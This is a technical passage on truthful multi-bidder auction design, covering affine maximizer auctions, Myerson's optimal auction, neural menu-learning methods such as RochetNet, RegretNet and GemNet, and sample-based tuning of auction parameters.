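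No combination of weights and boosts reproduces these choices. When the agents' preferences between b and c are weaker than 0.5 and a cannot win, the rule follows the stronger preference. An affine maximizer can match this only if both agents have the same weight and b and c have the same boost, but it would then have to pick b in the table.

The upper limit on values matters because it prevents outcome a from winning wherever the exception applies. In that region, agent 1 values c at more than 0.5, while the score of a is always below 0.5. If values were unlimited, a could win there too, and Roberts's theorem implies that no exception of this kind could then be truthful.

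Mishra and Sen prove that the theorem holds for such bounded values if the truthful rule is also neutral, in which case it must maximize a weighted sum of values, without boosts. But the proof still requires agents to have a separate value for every outcome, and bidders in an auction do not. Neutrality would also be a poor requirement for a seller, since it rules out reserve prices and bundle boosts.

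When the set of possible valuations is finite, truthful rules also need not be affine maximizers. Lin and Tran (2019), in *Two-Player Incentive Compatible Outcome Functions Are Affine Maximizers*, give a counterexample with three outcomes and two players who each have three possible valuations. They also prove that any truthful deterministic rule for two players becomes an affine maximizer if the second player's valuations are suitably changed. These changes can be large, and in their example one value goes from −5 to 4.3. The theorem therefore does not show that an affine maximizer comes close to the best revenue under the original valuations.

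### "Almost" affine maximizers

AMA papers often cite a theorem that deals directly with auctions, from *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions* (Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan, 2003). It covers auctions in which bidders may report a separate value for every bundle. If such an auction is truthful and satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives* and some technical conditions, it must be "almost" an affine maximizer. "Almost" means that the auction has the affine form when all values are high enough, but may behave differently when they are low.

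Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the choice between two allocations can change only if some bidder's values for those two allocations change. The earlier auction, with a double weight on item y only, violates this condition. Suppose bidder 1 values x and y at 0.5 each, and bidder 2 values them at 0.48 and 0.22. Bidder 1 wins both items. If bidder 1's values change to 0.3 and 0.7, and bidder 2's to 0.34 and 0.36, bidder 2 wins both, even though the pair is still worth 1.0 to bidder 1 and 0.7 to bidder 2.

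Lavi and colleagues show that this condition can be assumed without loss of generality in two cases: Roberts's setting, where values are unrestricted, and an auction with two bidders in which the seller must sell everything. Dobzinski and Nisan (2018), in *Multi-Unit Auctions*, explain that in the second case whatever one bidder does not win must go to the other, so each bidder's bundle determines the whole allocation. A seller who wants revenue usually needs the option of keeping items, so the second case usually does not apply. It also does not cover additive bidders, since the auction with different weights for x and y sells everything to two bidders but is not an affine maximizer.

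The word "almost" also matters for revenue, because reserve prices take effect when bids are low, and the theorem allows other rules there. If no bidder can value anything above 1, values may never be high enough for the theorem to apply.

Some later papers cite the theorem in support of AMAs without taking account of these limits. Duan and colleagues write that every truthful multi-item auction is almost an AMA "with some qualifications", provided that bidders care only about what they get and pay. They do not name the qualifications, and they apply AMAs to additive bidders and to lotteries. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites the same theorem as showing that AMAs are "approximately universal" under certain distributions. But the theorem describes the form of the allocation rule, involves no distribution of values, and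 gives no guarantee about revenue.

Both theorems also leave out lotteries, which can bring in extra revenue. Dobzinski (2018), in *An Impossibility Result for Truthful Combinatorial Auctions with Submodular Valuations*, notes that nobody has characterized the rules that are truthful on average over a lottery, even when values are unrestricted.

### Truthful auctions for identical items

Dobzinski and Nisan found truthful auctions that are not affine maximizers but still give items to the bidders who value them most, or nearly so. They studied *multi-unit auctions*, which sell m identical items. The aim is to maximize welfare, the total value bidders get from their items, rather than revenue. An auction has an *approximation ratio* of c if its welfare is always at least 1/c of the highest possible.

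Their *Triage auctions* for two bidders use VCG prices for some bids and depart from them for others. The table shows how bidder 2's prices depend on bidder 1's bids in an auction of two units. In this version, both bidders have a weight of 1 and the thresholds for changing prices are 0.2 and 0.8 of the bid for two units.

| Bidder 1's bid for one unit | Bidder 1's bid for two units | VCG price of one | VCG price of two | Triage price of one | Triage price of two |
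|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.225 | 1.125 |

If one unit is worth little to bidder 1, bidder 2 gets a discount on one unit. If bidder 1 values one unit almost as much as two, bidder 2 pays more for either quantity. The auction is truthful because each bidder gets the quantity they like best at prices set by the other's bid. It is hard to choose prices so that the two bidders never ask for more than two units in total.

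Suppose bidder 1 bids as in the first row, while bidder 2 values one unit at 0.85 and two at 0.9. VCG gives both units to bidder 1, for a welfare of 1. In the Triage auction, bidder 2 buys one unit for 0.8. Bidder 1 faces prices of 0.2125 for one unit and 1.0625 for two and buys nothing, so the other unit goes unsold and welfare is 0.85. The auction's approximation ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25. Moving the upper threshold toward 1 and the lower one toward 0 brings the ratio as close to 1 as the designer likes.

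Dobzinski and Nisan also prove that, for two units and two bidders, Triage auctions are the only truthful *scalable* auctions with a ratio below 2. An auction is scalable if measuring all values in another currency does not change who gets what. VCG is the Triage auction with thresholds at 0 and 1.

These results do not show that auctions outside the affine class achieve higher welfare. With unlimited computing time, VCG maximizes welfare. When there are many units, finding the best allocation can take too long, so designers use approximations such as *maximal-in-range* auctions, which run VCG on a restricted list of allocations. *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (2014) defines their allocation rules as affine maximizers with weights of 1 and no boosts. The best fast auctions of this type guarantee half the maximum welfare, a ratio of 2. Dobzinski and Nisan prove that no fast, scalable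 truthful auction can have a lower ratio, inside or outside the affine class. Dobzinski points out that triage auctions with lower ratios are not fast. Leucci and colleagues write that some truthful multi-unit auctions outperform every VCG-type auction, but Dobzinski and Nisan's theorems do not establish this.

### When Myerson's single-item auction is an AMA

For revenue, the single-item case gives a clearer comparison, because Myerson's theory identifies the optimal auction. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,1] and bidder 2's is uniform on [0,2]. Their virtual values are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2, so Myerson's auction picks the largest of 2b₁ − 1, 2b₂ − 2 and 0, where 0 stands for keeping the item. Halving all three numbers does not change which is largest, so the auction compares

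b₁ − 1/2, b₂ − 1 and 0.

This is an AMA with weights of 1, a boost of −1/2 on selling to bidder 1, a boost of −1 on selling to bidder 2, and no boost on keeping the item. If the bids are 0.8 and 1.1, the scores are 0.3 and 0.1. Bidder 1 wins despite bidding less and pays 0.6, the bid at which its score would equal bidder 2's.

The same conversion works whenever each bidder's virtual value is αᵢv − βᵢ with αᵢ positive, as it is for uniform and exponential distributions. The seller sets bidder i's weight to αᵢ and the boost for selling to them to −βᵢ. If all bidders share the same prior, virtual values can be nonlinear, as long as they increase with value. The highest bidder then has the highest virtual value, so the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price, which is also an AMA.

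When virtual values are curved and differ between bidders, Myerson's auction is in general not an AMA. Suppose bidder 1's value is uniform on [0,1], while the probability that bidder 2's value is at most v is v². Bidder 2's virtual value is then

φ₂(v) = v − (1 − v²)/(2v) = 3v/2 − 1/(2v),

which is zero at about 0.577. Above that reserve price, bidder 1 wins by bidding more than

1/2 + 3b₂/4 − 1/(4b₂).

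This threshold rises by 1.5 for each unit increase in b₂ near bidder 2's reserve price, but by only 1 when b₂ is close to 1. In an AMA that either sells the item outright or keeps it, the corresponding slope is always w₂/w₁. Allowing lotteries does not help, because the optimal auction here never uses them.

The optimal auction in this example earns about 0.511 on average. An AMA with the same two reserve prices and a weight ratio of 1.23 earns about 0.0001 less, because it sells to the wrong bidder only when the two virtual values are almost equal.

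### What follows for revenue

No theorem guarantees that the best truthful auction is an AMA, or that the best AMA earns nearly as much. The optimal auction is an AMA in some solved cases, such as the single-item cases above and Okada and Mikami's two-item case. But Sun and colleagues prove that when bidders' values are correlated, AMAs without lotteries can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the optimal revenue.

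The examples also show that in an AMA, the price of an allocation must be piecewise linear in a rival's bids, and the same ratio of the two bidders' weights must apply to every item. Other truthful auctions can use curved price functions or different ratios for different items, as long as the bidders' purchases never add up to more than the seller has.

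## Why one-bidder menus do not extend to several bidders

With one bidder, the seller can offer any menu of available bundles and prices and let the bidder choose, because no other bidder's purchase can conflict with that choice. Every truthful auction for one bidder amounts to such a menu, and by 2019 two neural networks could learn menus that earn almost the optimal revenue. With several bidders, each bidder still in effect chooses from a menu, but the menus must ensure that the bidders' choices never add up to more than the seller has, whatever the combination of bids.

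### One bidder: menus and convex functions

An auction is truthful exactly when a bidder's own bid cannot change the price of any outcome and an honest bidder gets the best outcome at those prices (Nisan's two conditions). With one bidder, those prices form a fixed menu, and the bid only selects an option from it.

Rochet described these auctions by the shape of a function, in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987). Take the earlier offer of both items for 4, or item x plus a 50% chance of item y for 2.5. If an additive bidder values x at s and y at t, honest bidding gives a utility of

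u(s, t) = max(0, s + 0.5t − 2.5, s + t − 4).

The utility from each option is a plane, and u is the highest of these planes at each point. This makes u *convex*, meaning that its graph only bends upward. Its slopes are the probabilities of getting the items. At s = 2.2 and t = 1.4, for example, the lottery is best and gives a utility of 0.4. A small rise in s raises utility by the same amount, because the bidder is sure to get x, while a small rise in t raises it by half as much.

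*Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning* states Rochet's result for an additive bidder. A function u comes from a truthful auction exactly when it is convex and all its slopes lie between 0 and 1. Individual rationality also requires that u is never negative. Anyone who has u can recover the auction. If g(v) is the list of slopes at valuation v, the bidder gets each item with the probability in g(v) and pays

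p(v) = g(v)·v − u(v).

In the example, that is 2.2 + 0.5 × 1.4 − 0.4 = 2.5, the price of the lottery.

The proof that this auction is truthful takes one line. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes, so for any other bid b,

u(v) ≥ u(b) + g(b)·(v − b) = g(b)·v − p(b).

The left side is the bidder's utility from honesty, and the right side is the utility from bidding b.

With one item, the slope condition means only that a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning. Rochet's abstract points out that several items require more. Suppose a bidder values item x at s and item y at t, both between 0 and 1, and the seller wants to give the bidder x with probability 0.5s + 0.2t and y with probability 0.5t. Each item's probability rises with the bidder's value for it, but no payments make this rule truthful. Under a truthful rule, both probabilities are slopes of the same function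 u. The effect of t on the chance of x and the effect of s on the chance of y are then the same second derivative of u, so they must be equal. Here the first effect is 0.2 and the second is 0.

### RochetNet and MenuNet

RochetNet, from *Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning*, builds the convex function directly. It stores K options, each with a lottery αₖ and a price pₖ. Given a bid b, it calculates αₖ·b − pₖ for every option and takes the largest of these and 0, the value of getting and paying nothing. The result is convex with slopes between 0 and 1 whatever the parameters are, so the auction stays truthful however training changes the lotteries and prices.

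Gradient descent needs revenue to change smoothly with the parameters, but a bidder's payment jumps when a price change makes them switch options. During training, RochetNet therefore replaces the bidder's choice with a softmax, which gives each option a share proportional to e^(cu), where u is the option's utility and c is a constant. If two options have utilities of 0.15 and 0.10, the better one gets 62% at c = 10 and 99.3% at c = 100. Dütting and colleagues set c to 1,000 in their experiments. After training, the bidder simply gets the option with the highest utility, so the final auction is exactly truthful.

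MenuNet, introduced in *Computer-aided mechanism design* (Shen, Tang and Zuo, 2018), produces the same kind of auction in a different way, using two networks. The first produces the menu, which always includes an option to leave without paying. It receives no bids, only the constant 1. The second represents the buyer and picks the option with the highest utility for each valuation. It needs no training because it only has to compute which option that is. A designer could replace it with a model of a risk-averse buyer or one based on data about real buyers. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* notes that MenuNet divides the possible valuations into a grid, whereas RochetNet draws random valuations from the prior.

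For two items with U[0,1] values, MenuNet's menu earns at least 99.9996% of the optimal revenue. With up to six such items, RochetNet earns 99.9% as much as the best auction theorists have found.

MenuNet's results also led Shen and colleagues to new theorems. If the seller of two U[0,1] items may list only three options, including the option to buy nothing, the best menu offers x for 2/3 or the pair for 5/6. This menu never sells y alone, even though the two items are alike. Its expected revenue is 59/108, or about 0.546. In another case, where the bidder's values s for x and t for y are uniform over all pairs with s/2 + t ≤ 1, the best menu offers both items for about 0.862, or y plus a 50% chance of x for 2/3.

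Neither network restricts the seller to a special kind of truthful auction. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent planes, so a menu with enough options can approximate any such function as closely as desired. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* shows that if the bidder's values for m items add up to at most 1, the seller can round the lotteries in a large menu to a grid and adjust the prices, leaving at most ⌈4/ε²⌉^m different lotteries and losing at most ε in revenue. For two items and ε = 0.1, that is 160,000 lotteries. Trained networks need far fewer. In a test where the optimal menu is infinite, Dütting and colleagues gave RochetNet 10,000 options, and bidders in a large sample chose only 59 of them.

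### Several bidders: one menu each

Menus can also describe auctions with several bidders. Bidder i's menu is the list of every bundle and price that bidder i could get by changing their own bid while the others' bids stay fixed. By a theorem that Peter Hammond published in 1979, an auction is truthful exactly when an honest bidder always gets the best option on their menu, whatever the others bid. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) proves the theorem in a few lines for rules that match applicants to institutions.

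*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) states the theorem for settings in which people may care about only part of the outcome. A bidder's menu then needs to list only their own bundles and prices, not what the others receive. Economists also call the theorem the taxation principle. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that Hammond's original version concerned large economies, and that with a finite number of participants each menu depends on the others' reports. For example, a bidder in a second-price auction can either get nothing and pay nothing, or get the item and pay the highest rival bid.

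Hammond's theorem starts from an existing auction, which already gives out no more than the seller has. A designer who starts from the menus has to ensure this separately. Wang and colleagues call the extra condition *menu compatibility*. If bidder i's best option includes item j with probability aᵢⱼ, then for every item and every combination of bids,

a₁ⱼ + a₂ⱼ + … + aₙⱼ ≤ 1.

If the menus meet this condition, each bidder gets their best option, and no bidder's own bid changes their menu, the auction is truthful.

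Rochet's characterization extends in the same way. As Curry and colleagues explain, once the others' bids are fixed, each bidder's utility must be a convex function of their own values. The slopes of these functions are the bidders' chances of getting each item, so the bidders' slopes for any one item must add up to at most 1 at every combination of bids. A network can easily represent one convex function per bidder, but making their slopes satisfy this condition everywhere is much harder.

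### A clash and a failed repair

The problem arises even with a single item. Suppose two bidders have values drawn from U[0,1], and each can buy the item for 0.8 times the other's bid. Neither bidder can affect their own price. If their values are 0.6 and 0.7, bidder 1 can buy for 0.56 and bidder 2 for 0.48, so both want the only copy. This happens whenever the lower value is more than 80% of the higher one, which is 20% of the time.

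A seller might try to fix this by giving each bidder half the item, or a 50% chance of getting it, at half the price. If both bid honestly, bidder 1 gets half the item for 0.28 and gains 0.3 − 0.28 = 0.02. If bidder 1 instead bids 0.9, bidder 2's price rises to 0.72, and bidder 2 no longer wants the item. Bidder 1 then gets all of it for 0.56 and gains 0.04.

Bidder 2 has the same incentive. Bidding 0.9 would raise bidder 1's price to 0.72 and double bidder 2's gain from 0.11 to 0.22. But if both bid 0.9, each gets half the item for 0.36, so bidder 1 loses 0.06 and bidder 2 loses 0.01. The best bid now depends on what the rival bids, and truthful auctions are meant to remove that guesswork.

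Each menu is truthful on its own, but scaling down everyone's share when the bidders ask for too much makes what bidder 1 gets depend on whether bidder 2 also buys. Bidder 2's decision depends on bidder 2's price, which bidder 1's bid sets, so bidder 1 can affect their own share by changing their bid. Wang and colleagues reject scaling for this reason. Giving the item to the higher bidder at their menu price also fails. If bidder 1 values the item at 0.6, they would get nothing by bidding 0.6, but could bid 0.75, win the item for 0.56 and gain 0.04.

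Training would make such clashes more common if it rewarded only revenue. When the two bidders' payments are simply added up, the menus with the 0.8 rule seem to earn 0.373, more than the 0.333 from a second-price auction. Offering each bidder the item for 0.5 seems to earn 0.5, but no truthful auction for one item can earn more than 5/12, or about 0.417. The total is too high because both bidders want the item a quarter of the time, and adding their payments then counts two sales of the same item. If the seller had unlimited copies, as with a downloadable file, both sales could go through, and the auction would split into separate one-bidder problems.

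One easy way to construct compatible menus is to put the bidders in a fixed order and let each choose from whatever is left. In the matching problems that Gonczarowski and colleagues study, this rule is called serial dictatorship. It is obviously truthful because no bidder can influence what is left when their turn comes. With one item and two U[0,1] bidders, the best prices under this rule are 0.625 for the first bidder and 0.5 for the second. Expected revenue is 0.391, less than the optimal 0.417, partly because a high bid from the second bidder cannot raise the first bidder's price. To use competition to set both prices, the seller has to let each bidder's menu depend on the other's bid, but the resulting menus may be incompatible.

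### Three aims

Curry and colleagues argue that a method for learning auctions should produce exactly truthful auctions, handle several bidders and items, and be able to represent the optimal auction if it has enough parameters. In 2022 they wrote that no existing method met all three aims. Wang and colleagues later met them for additive and unit-demand bidders with GemNet, which learns a separate menu for each bidder and adjusts the prices after training to make the menus compatible.

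| Method | Exactly truthful | Several bidders and items | Can represent any truthful auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RochetNet, MenuNet | yes | no | yes |
| RegretNet | no | yes | yes |
| AMA | yes | yes | no |
| GemNet | yes | yes | yes |

The last column is about what each method can represent with enough parameters. Training may still end at a worse auction.

Several bidders are easier to handle when there is only one item. Dütting and colleagues also designed MyersonNet, which learns a strictly increasing function for each bidder. It applies these functions to the bids, runs a second-price auction on the results, and converts the winner's price back into money. Any strictly increasing functions give a truthful auction, and the optimal auction has this form if virtual values rise strictly with values. Each bidder has only one value, so the network can put all the bids on a common scale and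 sell to the bidder who ranks highest. With several items, a bidder may value one highly and another very little, so a single number can't describe the bidder's values.

### How RegretNet works

RegretNet guarantees feasibility but not exact truthfulness. It has two neural networks, which both take all the bids as input. The allocation network calculates a score for each bidder and item, and a score for leaving each item unsold. A softmax then turns the scores for each item into probabilities. If two bidders each have a score of 1 and leaving the item unsold has a score of 0, each bidder gets the item with probability 0.42, and it stays unsold with probability 0.16. The probabilities for an item always add up to 1, so the auction never allocates more than the seller has.

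The payment network produces a number between 0 and 1 for each bidder. The bidder pays this fraction of their allocation's value according to their bid. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than the allocation is worth to them, which makes the auction individually rational.

The two networks do not guarantee that bidders do best by bidding truthfully. Each bidder's own bid goes into both networks, so it can affect their price as well as what they get. For example, a network that always set the fraction to 1 would charge bidders the full value they reported for their allocation, and they would do better by bidding less. Training has to discourage such rules by measuring regret.

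For each sampled set of valuations, training starts with a false bid for each bidder and adjusts it by gradient steps to raise that bidder's utility, holding the other bids fixed. The utility gained over honest bidding estimates the bidder's regret. Training then adjusts the two networks to raise revenue and reduce average regret.

Dütting and colleagues handle this trade-off with the *augmented Lagrangian method*, which subtracts two penalties from revenue. One is proportional to each bidder's average regret and the other to the square of that regret. At regular intervals, the method increases the rate of the first penalty for any bidder whose regret is still positive. If average regret reached exactly zero, the auction would be truthful except perhaps for a set of valuations with probability zero. In practice some regret remains, and the search for false bids can miss the one that would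 profit a bidder most.

In return, RegretNet does not need a theory of which auctions are truthful, and it avoids the huge linear programs of earlier automated mechanism design. With two bidders, three items and only five possible values per item, Dütting and colleagues' linear program took 69 hours, while RegretNet took just over 9 hours and found an auction with lower regret.

RegretNet's remaining regret can inflate its revenue even with one bidder. On a benchmark where the optimal truthful auction earns 0.550, RegretNet earned 0.554 with average regret below 0.001, while RochetNet earned 0.550.

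### How an AMA avoids the clash

An AMA also gives each bidder a menu that their own bid cannot change. Bidder i's price for a bundle is the lowest Pᵢ(A) among the listed allocations that give them that bundle. All the bidders' prices come from the same scores, so the AMA does not have to reconcile their choices afterwards.

In the one-item example, the seller can still let bidder 1 buy for 0.8 times bidder 2's bid by setting the weights to 1 and 0.8. But then bidder 2's price is bidder 1's bid divided by 0.8. With values of 0.6 and 0.7, bidder 1's price is 0.56 and bidder 2's is 0.75, so only bidder 1 wants the item. The weights that lower one bidder's price raise the other's by exactly enough that they never both want the item.

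The general argument uses Rochet's slopes. Let W* be the highest affine welfare of any listed allocation, as a function of all the bids. As in the proof of individual rationality, an honest bidder i's utility is (1/wᵢ) [W* − max Oᵢ], where max Oᵢ does not depend on bidder i's values. If bidder i's value for item j rises slightly, W* rises by wᵢaᵢⱼ times as much, where aᵢⱼ is bidder i's probability of getting item j in the winning allocation. Dividing by wᵢ shows that bidder i's utility has slope aᵢⱼ in that value. The slopes of all the bidders' utility functions therefore come from one allocation on the list. If every allocation on the list is feasible, the slopes for each item add up to at most 1 across bidders.

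The earlier two-item auction shows how the menus stay compatible. Bidder 1 values x and y at 0.9 and 0.2, and bidder 2 values them at 0.3 and 0.7. The weights are 1, and the seller adds a boost to allocations that give both items to one bidder. The table shows the options that matter on each menu.

| Bundle boost | Bidder 1's price of x | Bidder 1's price of both | Bidder 1's best option | Bidder 2's price of y | Bidder 2's price of both | Bidder 2's best option |
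|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | x | 0.6 | 1.1 | y |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | both | 0.8 | 1.1 | nothing |

When the boost passes 0.5, bidder 1 starts to prefer the pair to x alone, and bidder 2's price for y rises above 0.7, bidder 2's value for y. At exactly 0.5, both bidders are indifferent. If they broke their ties separately, bidder 1 might take the pair while bidder 2 also took y, so the auction has to break ties for everyone at once. An AMA does this by choosing a single allocation.

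### With one bidder, an AMA becomes RochetNet

A one-bidder AMA is a price list. If the weight is 1 and selling nothing has the highest boost, 0, option A costs −λ(A). The auction picks the option that maximizes b(A) + λ(A), the bidder's value minus the price. RochetNet does the same calculation with pₖ = −λ(Aₖ), so learning the lotteries and boosts of a one-bidder AMA is the same as learning a RochetNet menu.

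If another option has a higher boost than selling nothing, the prices change. Option A then costs λ_max − λ(A), where λ_max is the highest boost on the list, so the option with the highest boost is free. Suppose the boosts are 0 for selling nothing, 0.2 for selling x, and −0.3 for selling both items. The bidder can then have x for free or both items for 0.5. If selling nothing has the highest boost, raising that boost by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the price of everything else. If the list does not include selling nothing, the bidder can always get something for free. For example, a second-price auction without a reserve price gives the item away when only one bidder turns up.

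With a second bidder, the same parameters must also determine how each bidder's menu changes with the rival's bids. Suppose the seller wants an AMA that offers either bidder the optimal one-bidder menu whenever the other bids zero on both items. For U[0,1] values, that menu charges 2/3 for one item and about 0.862 for the pair. The seller uses no lotteries, gives both bidders a weight of 1, and treats the bidders and items alike. If the boost for selling nothing is 0, the boost for selling only one item must be −2/3, and the boost for selling both to the same bidder must be about −0.862. The only number left to choose is the boost for giving each bidder one item, which can be at most −2/3. This choice fixes both bidders' menus for every possible rival bid. Without the affine restriction, the seller could choose a different menu for each rival bid, as long as the bidders' choices never gave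 both of them the same item.

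## Tuning the parameters from sampled bids before neural networks

Every choice of weights and boosts gives a truthful auction, so a seller can search for the choice that earns the most without checking truthfulness. Starting in 2004, researchers did this by drawing *bid profiles* from the prior, each containing one valuation per bidder, and measuring each candidate auction's revenue on them. Likhodedov and Sandholm state that any truthful deterministic auction designed without samples or other information about the bidders earns an arbitrarily small share of the optimal revenue under some priors.

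### How revenue depends on the parameters

In the two-item example, raising the bundle boost past 0.5 makes revenue drop from 1.5 to 1.0. Revenue averaged over several bid profiles has several such drops. In a second profile, for example, bidder 1 values x at 0.6 and y at 0.5, and bidder 2 values x at 0.5 and y at 0.6. Revenue from this profile rises from 1.0 to 1.2 as the boost approaches 0.1, then drops to 1.1 and stays there.

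| Bundle boost | Revenue from first profile | Revenue from second profile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| just under 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| just over 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.90 |
| just under 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.30 |
| just over 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.05 |

A search that starts from VCG and raises the boost in small steps while revenue improves will stop just under 0.1. Revenue there is 0.95, and the search never reaches the higher peak of 1.30. Optimization problems with several peaks like this are called non-convex.

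With many samples, the drops become small and the curve looks smooth. Likhodedov and Sandholm state that if values have a continuous distribution, expected revenue is continuous in the weights and boosts and has a slope almost everywhere. But averaging the slopes on individual samples does not give the slope of expected revenue, because it leaves out the drops, each of which happens at a single value of the boost. With two U[0,1] bidders, revenue on a sample has a slope of 2 if the auction splits the items and 0 if one bidder gets both, so the average slope is never negative. A seller who followed it would keep raising the boost toward 1, where revenue is 0.767, instead of stopping at 1/3, where it is 0.786.

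Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2017), in *A General Theory of Sample Complexity for Multi-Item Profit Maximization*, an early version of *Generalization Guarantees for Multi-item Profit Maximization*, describe how revenue varies with the parameters when the seller can boost any allocation. The payments depend on n + 1 winning allocations: the best one with all n bidders present, and the best one without each bidder in turn. While these stay the same and all weights are 1, every payment is a constant plus the difference between two boosts, so revenue is linear in the boosts. It can jump only where two allocations tie. With m items, at most (n+1)^(2m) pairs of allocations could tie for each of the n + 1 winning allocations, so one sample creates at most (n+1)^(2m+1) boundaries between linear pieces, or 243 for two bidders and two items. Every additional sample adds its own boundaries. If the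 weights can vary too, revenue is linear only after a change of variables, because each payment is divided by a weight.

Finding the best boosts within one of these pieces is a linear program, but the number of pieces makes the whole problem hard. Guo, Hata and Babar used linear programming to tune AMAs in 2017.

### Hill climbing on samples

Likhodedov and Sandholm searched by hill climbing, which makes small changes to the parameters and keeps those that raise revenue. They estimated revenue by running each auction on 100,000 sampled bid profiles. To avoid getting stuck at a poor local maximum, they restarted the search from every point on a fine grid of parameters. This method is not guaranteed to find the best parameters, but they thought it extremely likely to do so in their examples, which all had two bidders and two items.

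They searched both the full AMA class and VVCAs, whose boosts are sums of one term per bidder. In two of their three settings, each bidder's value for the pair differed from the sum of their values for the two items by an amount drawn uniformly from [−1,1].

| Bidder 1's value per item | Bidder 2's value per item | Extra value of the pair | VCG revenue | Best AMA found | Best VVCA found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
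| U[0,1] | U[0,1] | none | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| U[1,2] | U[1,2] | U[−1,1] | 2.45 | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| U[1,2] | U[1,5] | U[−1,1] | 2.85 | 4.21 | 4.20 |

The largest gain over VCG, 48%, came in the last setting, where bidder 2 is much stronger. When bidder 2 wins both items under VCG, they pay only what the pair is worth to bidder 1, which averages 3. Weights and boosts let the seller charge more. In all three settings, the AMA and VVCA results were within each other's margins of error, so restricting the boosts lost little revenue in these small auctions.

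For VCG in the second setting, the paper gives a revenue estimate of 2.45 but a confidence interval of 2.72 to 2.78. The interval must be wrong, because VCG revenue here equals the sum of the two bidders' values for the pair minus the value of the winning allocation. The sum averages 6 and the winning allocation's value averages at least 3.4, so VCG cannot earn more than about 2.6 on average.

Larger auctions are much harder to tune. For each sample, the seller must find the winning allocation with all the bidders and again with each bidder removed. With general bids on bundles, this problem is NP-complete, although software can solve fairly large cases. Likhodedov and Sandholm also state that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell which of two values for a boost earns more, even if the seller knows the bids, so there is no quick general way to decide which boosts can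 safely be left at zero. For large auctions, they suggest starting from VCG and adjusting the parameters until revenue reaches a local maximum, which at least improves on VCG.

*Automated Design of Revenue-Maximizing Combinatorial Auctions* extended this work by constructing VVCAs that guarantee a share of the optimal revenue, both for additive bidders with a limited supply of items and for goods in unlimited supply, such as music downloads. The guarantee is logarithmic, so the gap from the optimal revenue can grow without limit, but only slowly. For general valuations, the paper used economic reasoning to guide the search on samples. Its algorithms scaled much better than earlier methods for automated mechanism design and found the highest revenues then known for deterministic auctions in the settings tested.

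### Solving a small case exactly

Tang and Sandholm avoided sampling by studying a class of auctions with few enough parameters to optimize by calculus. With two items, a mixed bundling auction with reserve prices has only three parameters. They divided the rival's possible bids into zones with one price formula each, calculated the expected payment in each zone, and added these up. They then looked for parameters at which the derivative of revenue with respect to each parameter is zero. There can be several solutions, so they compared the revenue at each one and at the edges of the allowed range.

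The table gives their results for two additive bidders with the same prior. Values for y are uniform on [0,1], and the distribution of values for x varies.

| Density of values for x | Reserve price of x | Reserve price of y | Bundle boost | Revenue | Two separate Myerson auctions | Pair only, with best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (uniform) | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.265 | 0.871 | 0.833 | 0.839 |
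| 2v (high values more likely) | 0.641 | 0.581 | 0.225 | 1.037 | 1.001 | 1.002 |
| 2 − 2v (low values more likely) | 0.415 | 0.575 | 0.266 | 0.709 | 0.672 | 0.688 |

The optimized auction earns 3% to 4% more than the better of the two simple methods in each case. Revenue changes little when the parameters are close to optimal. In the uniform case, reserve prices of 0.5 and a boost of 0.25 still earn 0.861.

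These results also showed that the sampled searches had missed better parameters. Tang and Sandholm report that, in the uniform case, later searches had found an AMA earning 0.860 and a VVCA earning 0.838. Both classes contain every mixed bundling auction with reserve prices, so both include parameters that earn at least 0.871. The 2004 estimates of 0.88 and 0.87 were higher than the later searches' results, but had a margin of error of 0.02. When Tang and Sandholm restarted one of the search algorithms from their own solution instead of VCG, it reached 0.872.

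The calculation is hard to extend to more bidders or items. With three bidders, there are already too many cases to handle, so Tang and Sandholm replaced a bidder's rivals with a single imaginary one whose value for each item is the highest of the rivals' values. Three items would need at least four bundle boosts, one for each pair and one for all three.

### How many samples are enough

An auction tuned on samples may fit them too closely and earn less from new bidders. Suppose there are two items, x and y, and two bidders who each want a different item and value it at 1. Bidder 1 is equally likely to want x or y, but in all of the seller's samples, bidder 1 wants x. The seller then gives a boost of 0.9 to every allocation except the one that sells x to bidder 1 and y to bidder 2.

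On the samples, that allocation still wins with a score of 2, since no other scores above 1.9. If either bidder were absent, the auction could switch to an allocation with the boost, so each bidder pays 0.9 and revenue is 1.8. But when bidder 1 wants y, the winning allocation already has the boost, so neither bidder's presence makes the other worse off and revenue is 0.

With only two possible profiles, a few samples will probably include both. In 2016, Balcan and colleagues generalized the example to n^m − n equally likely profiles, which is 59,046 for three bidders and ten items. For any set of sampled profiles, some choice of boosts makes the auction earn at least 1.8 on each of them and nothing on the rest. The number of samples needed for a λ-auction or an AMA can therefore grow as fast as n^m. A similar construction shows that VVCAs can need on the order of 2^m samples.

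The same paper calculated how many samples are always enough to ensure that, with high probability, the average revenue of every auction in the class on the samples is within ε of its expected revenue. The auction with the highest average revenue then has expected revenue within 2ε of the best in the class, since the two auctions' averages can each be off by at most ε. If a search finds only an auction whose average revenue is within ρ of the highest, the loss increases by at most ρ.

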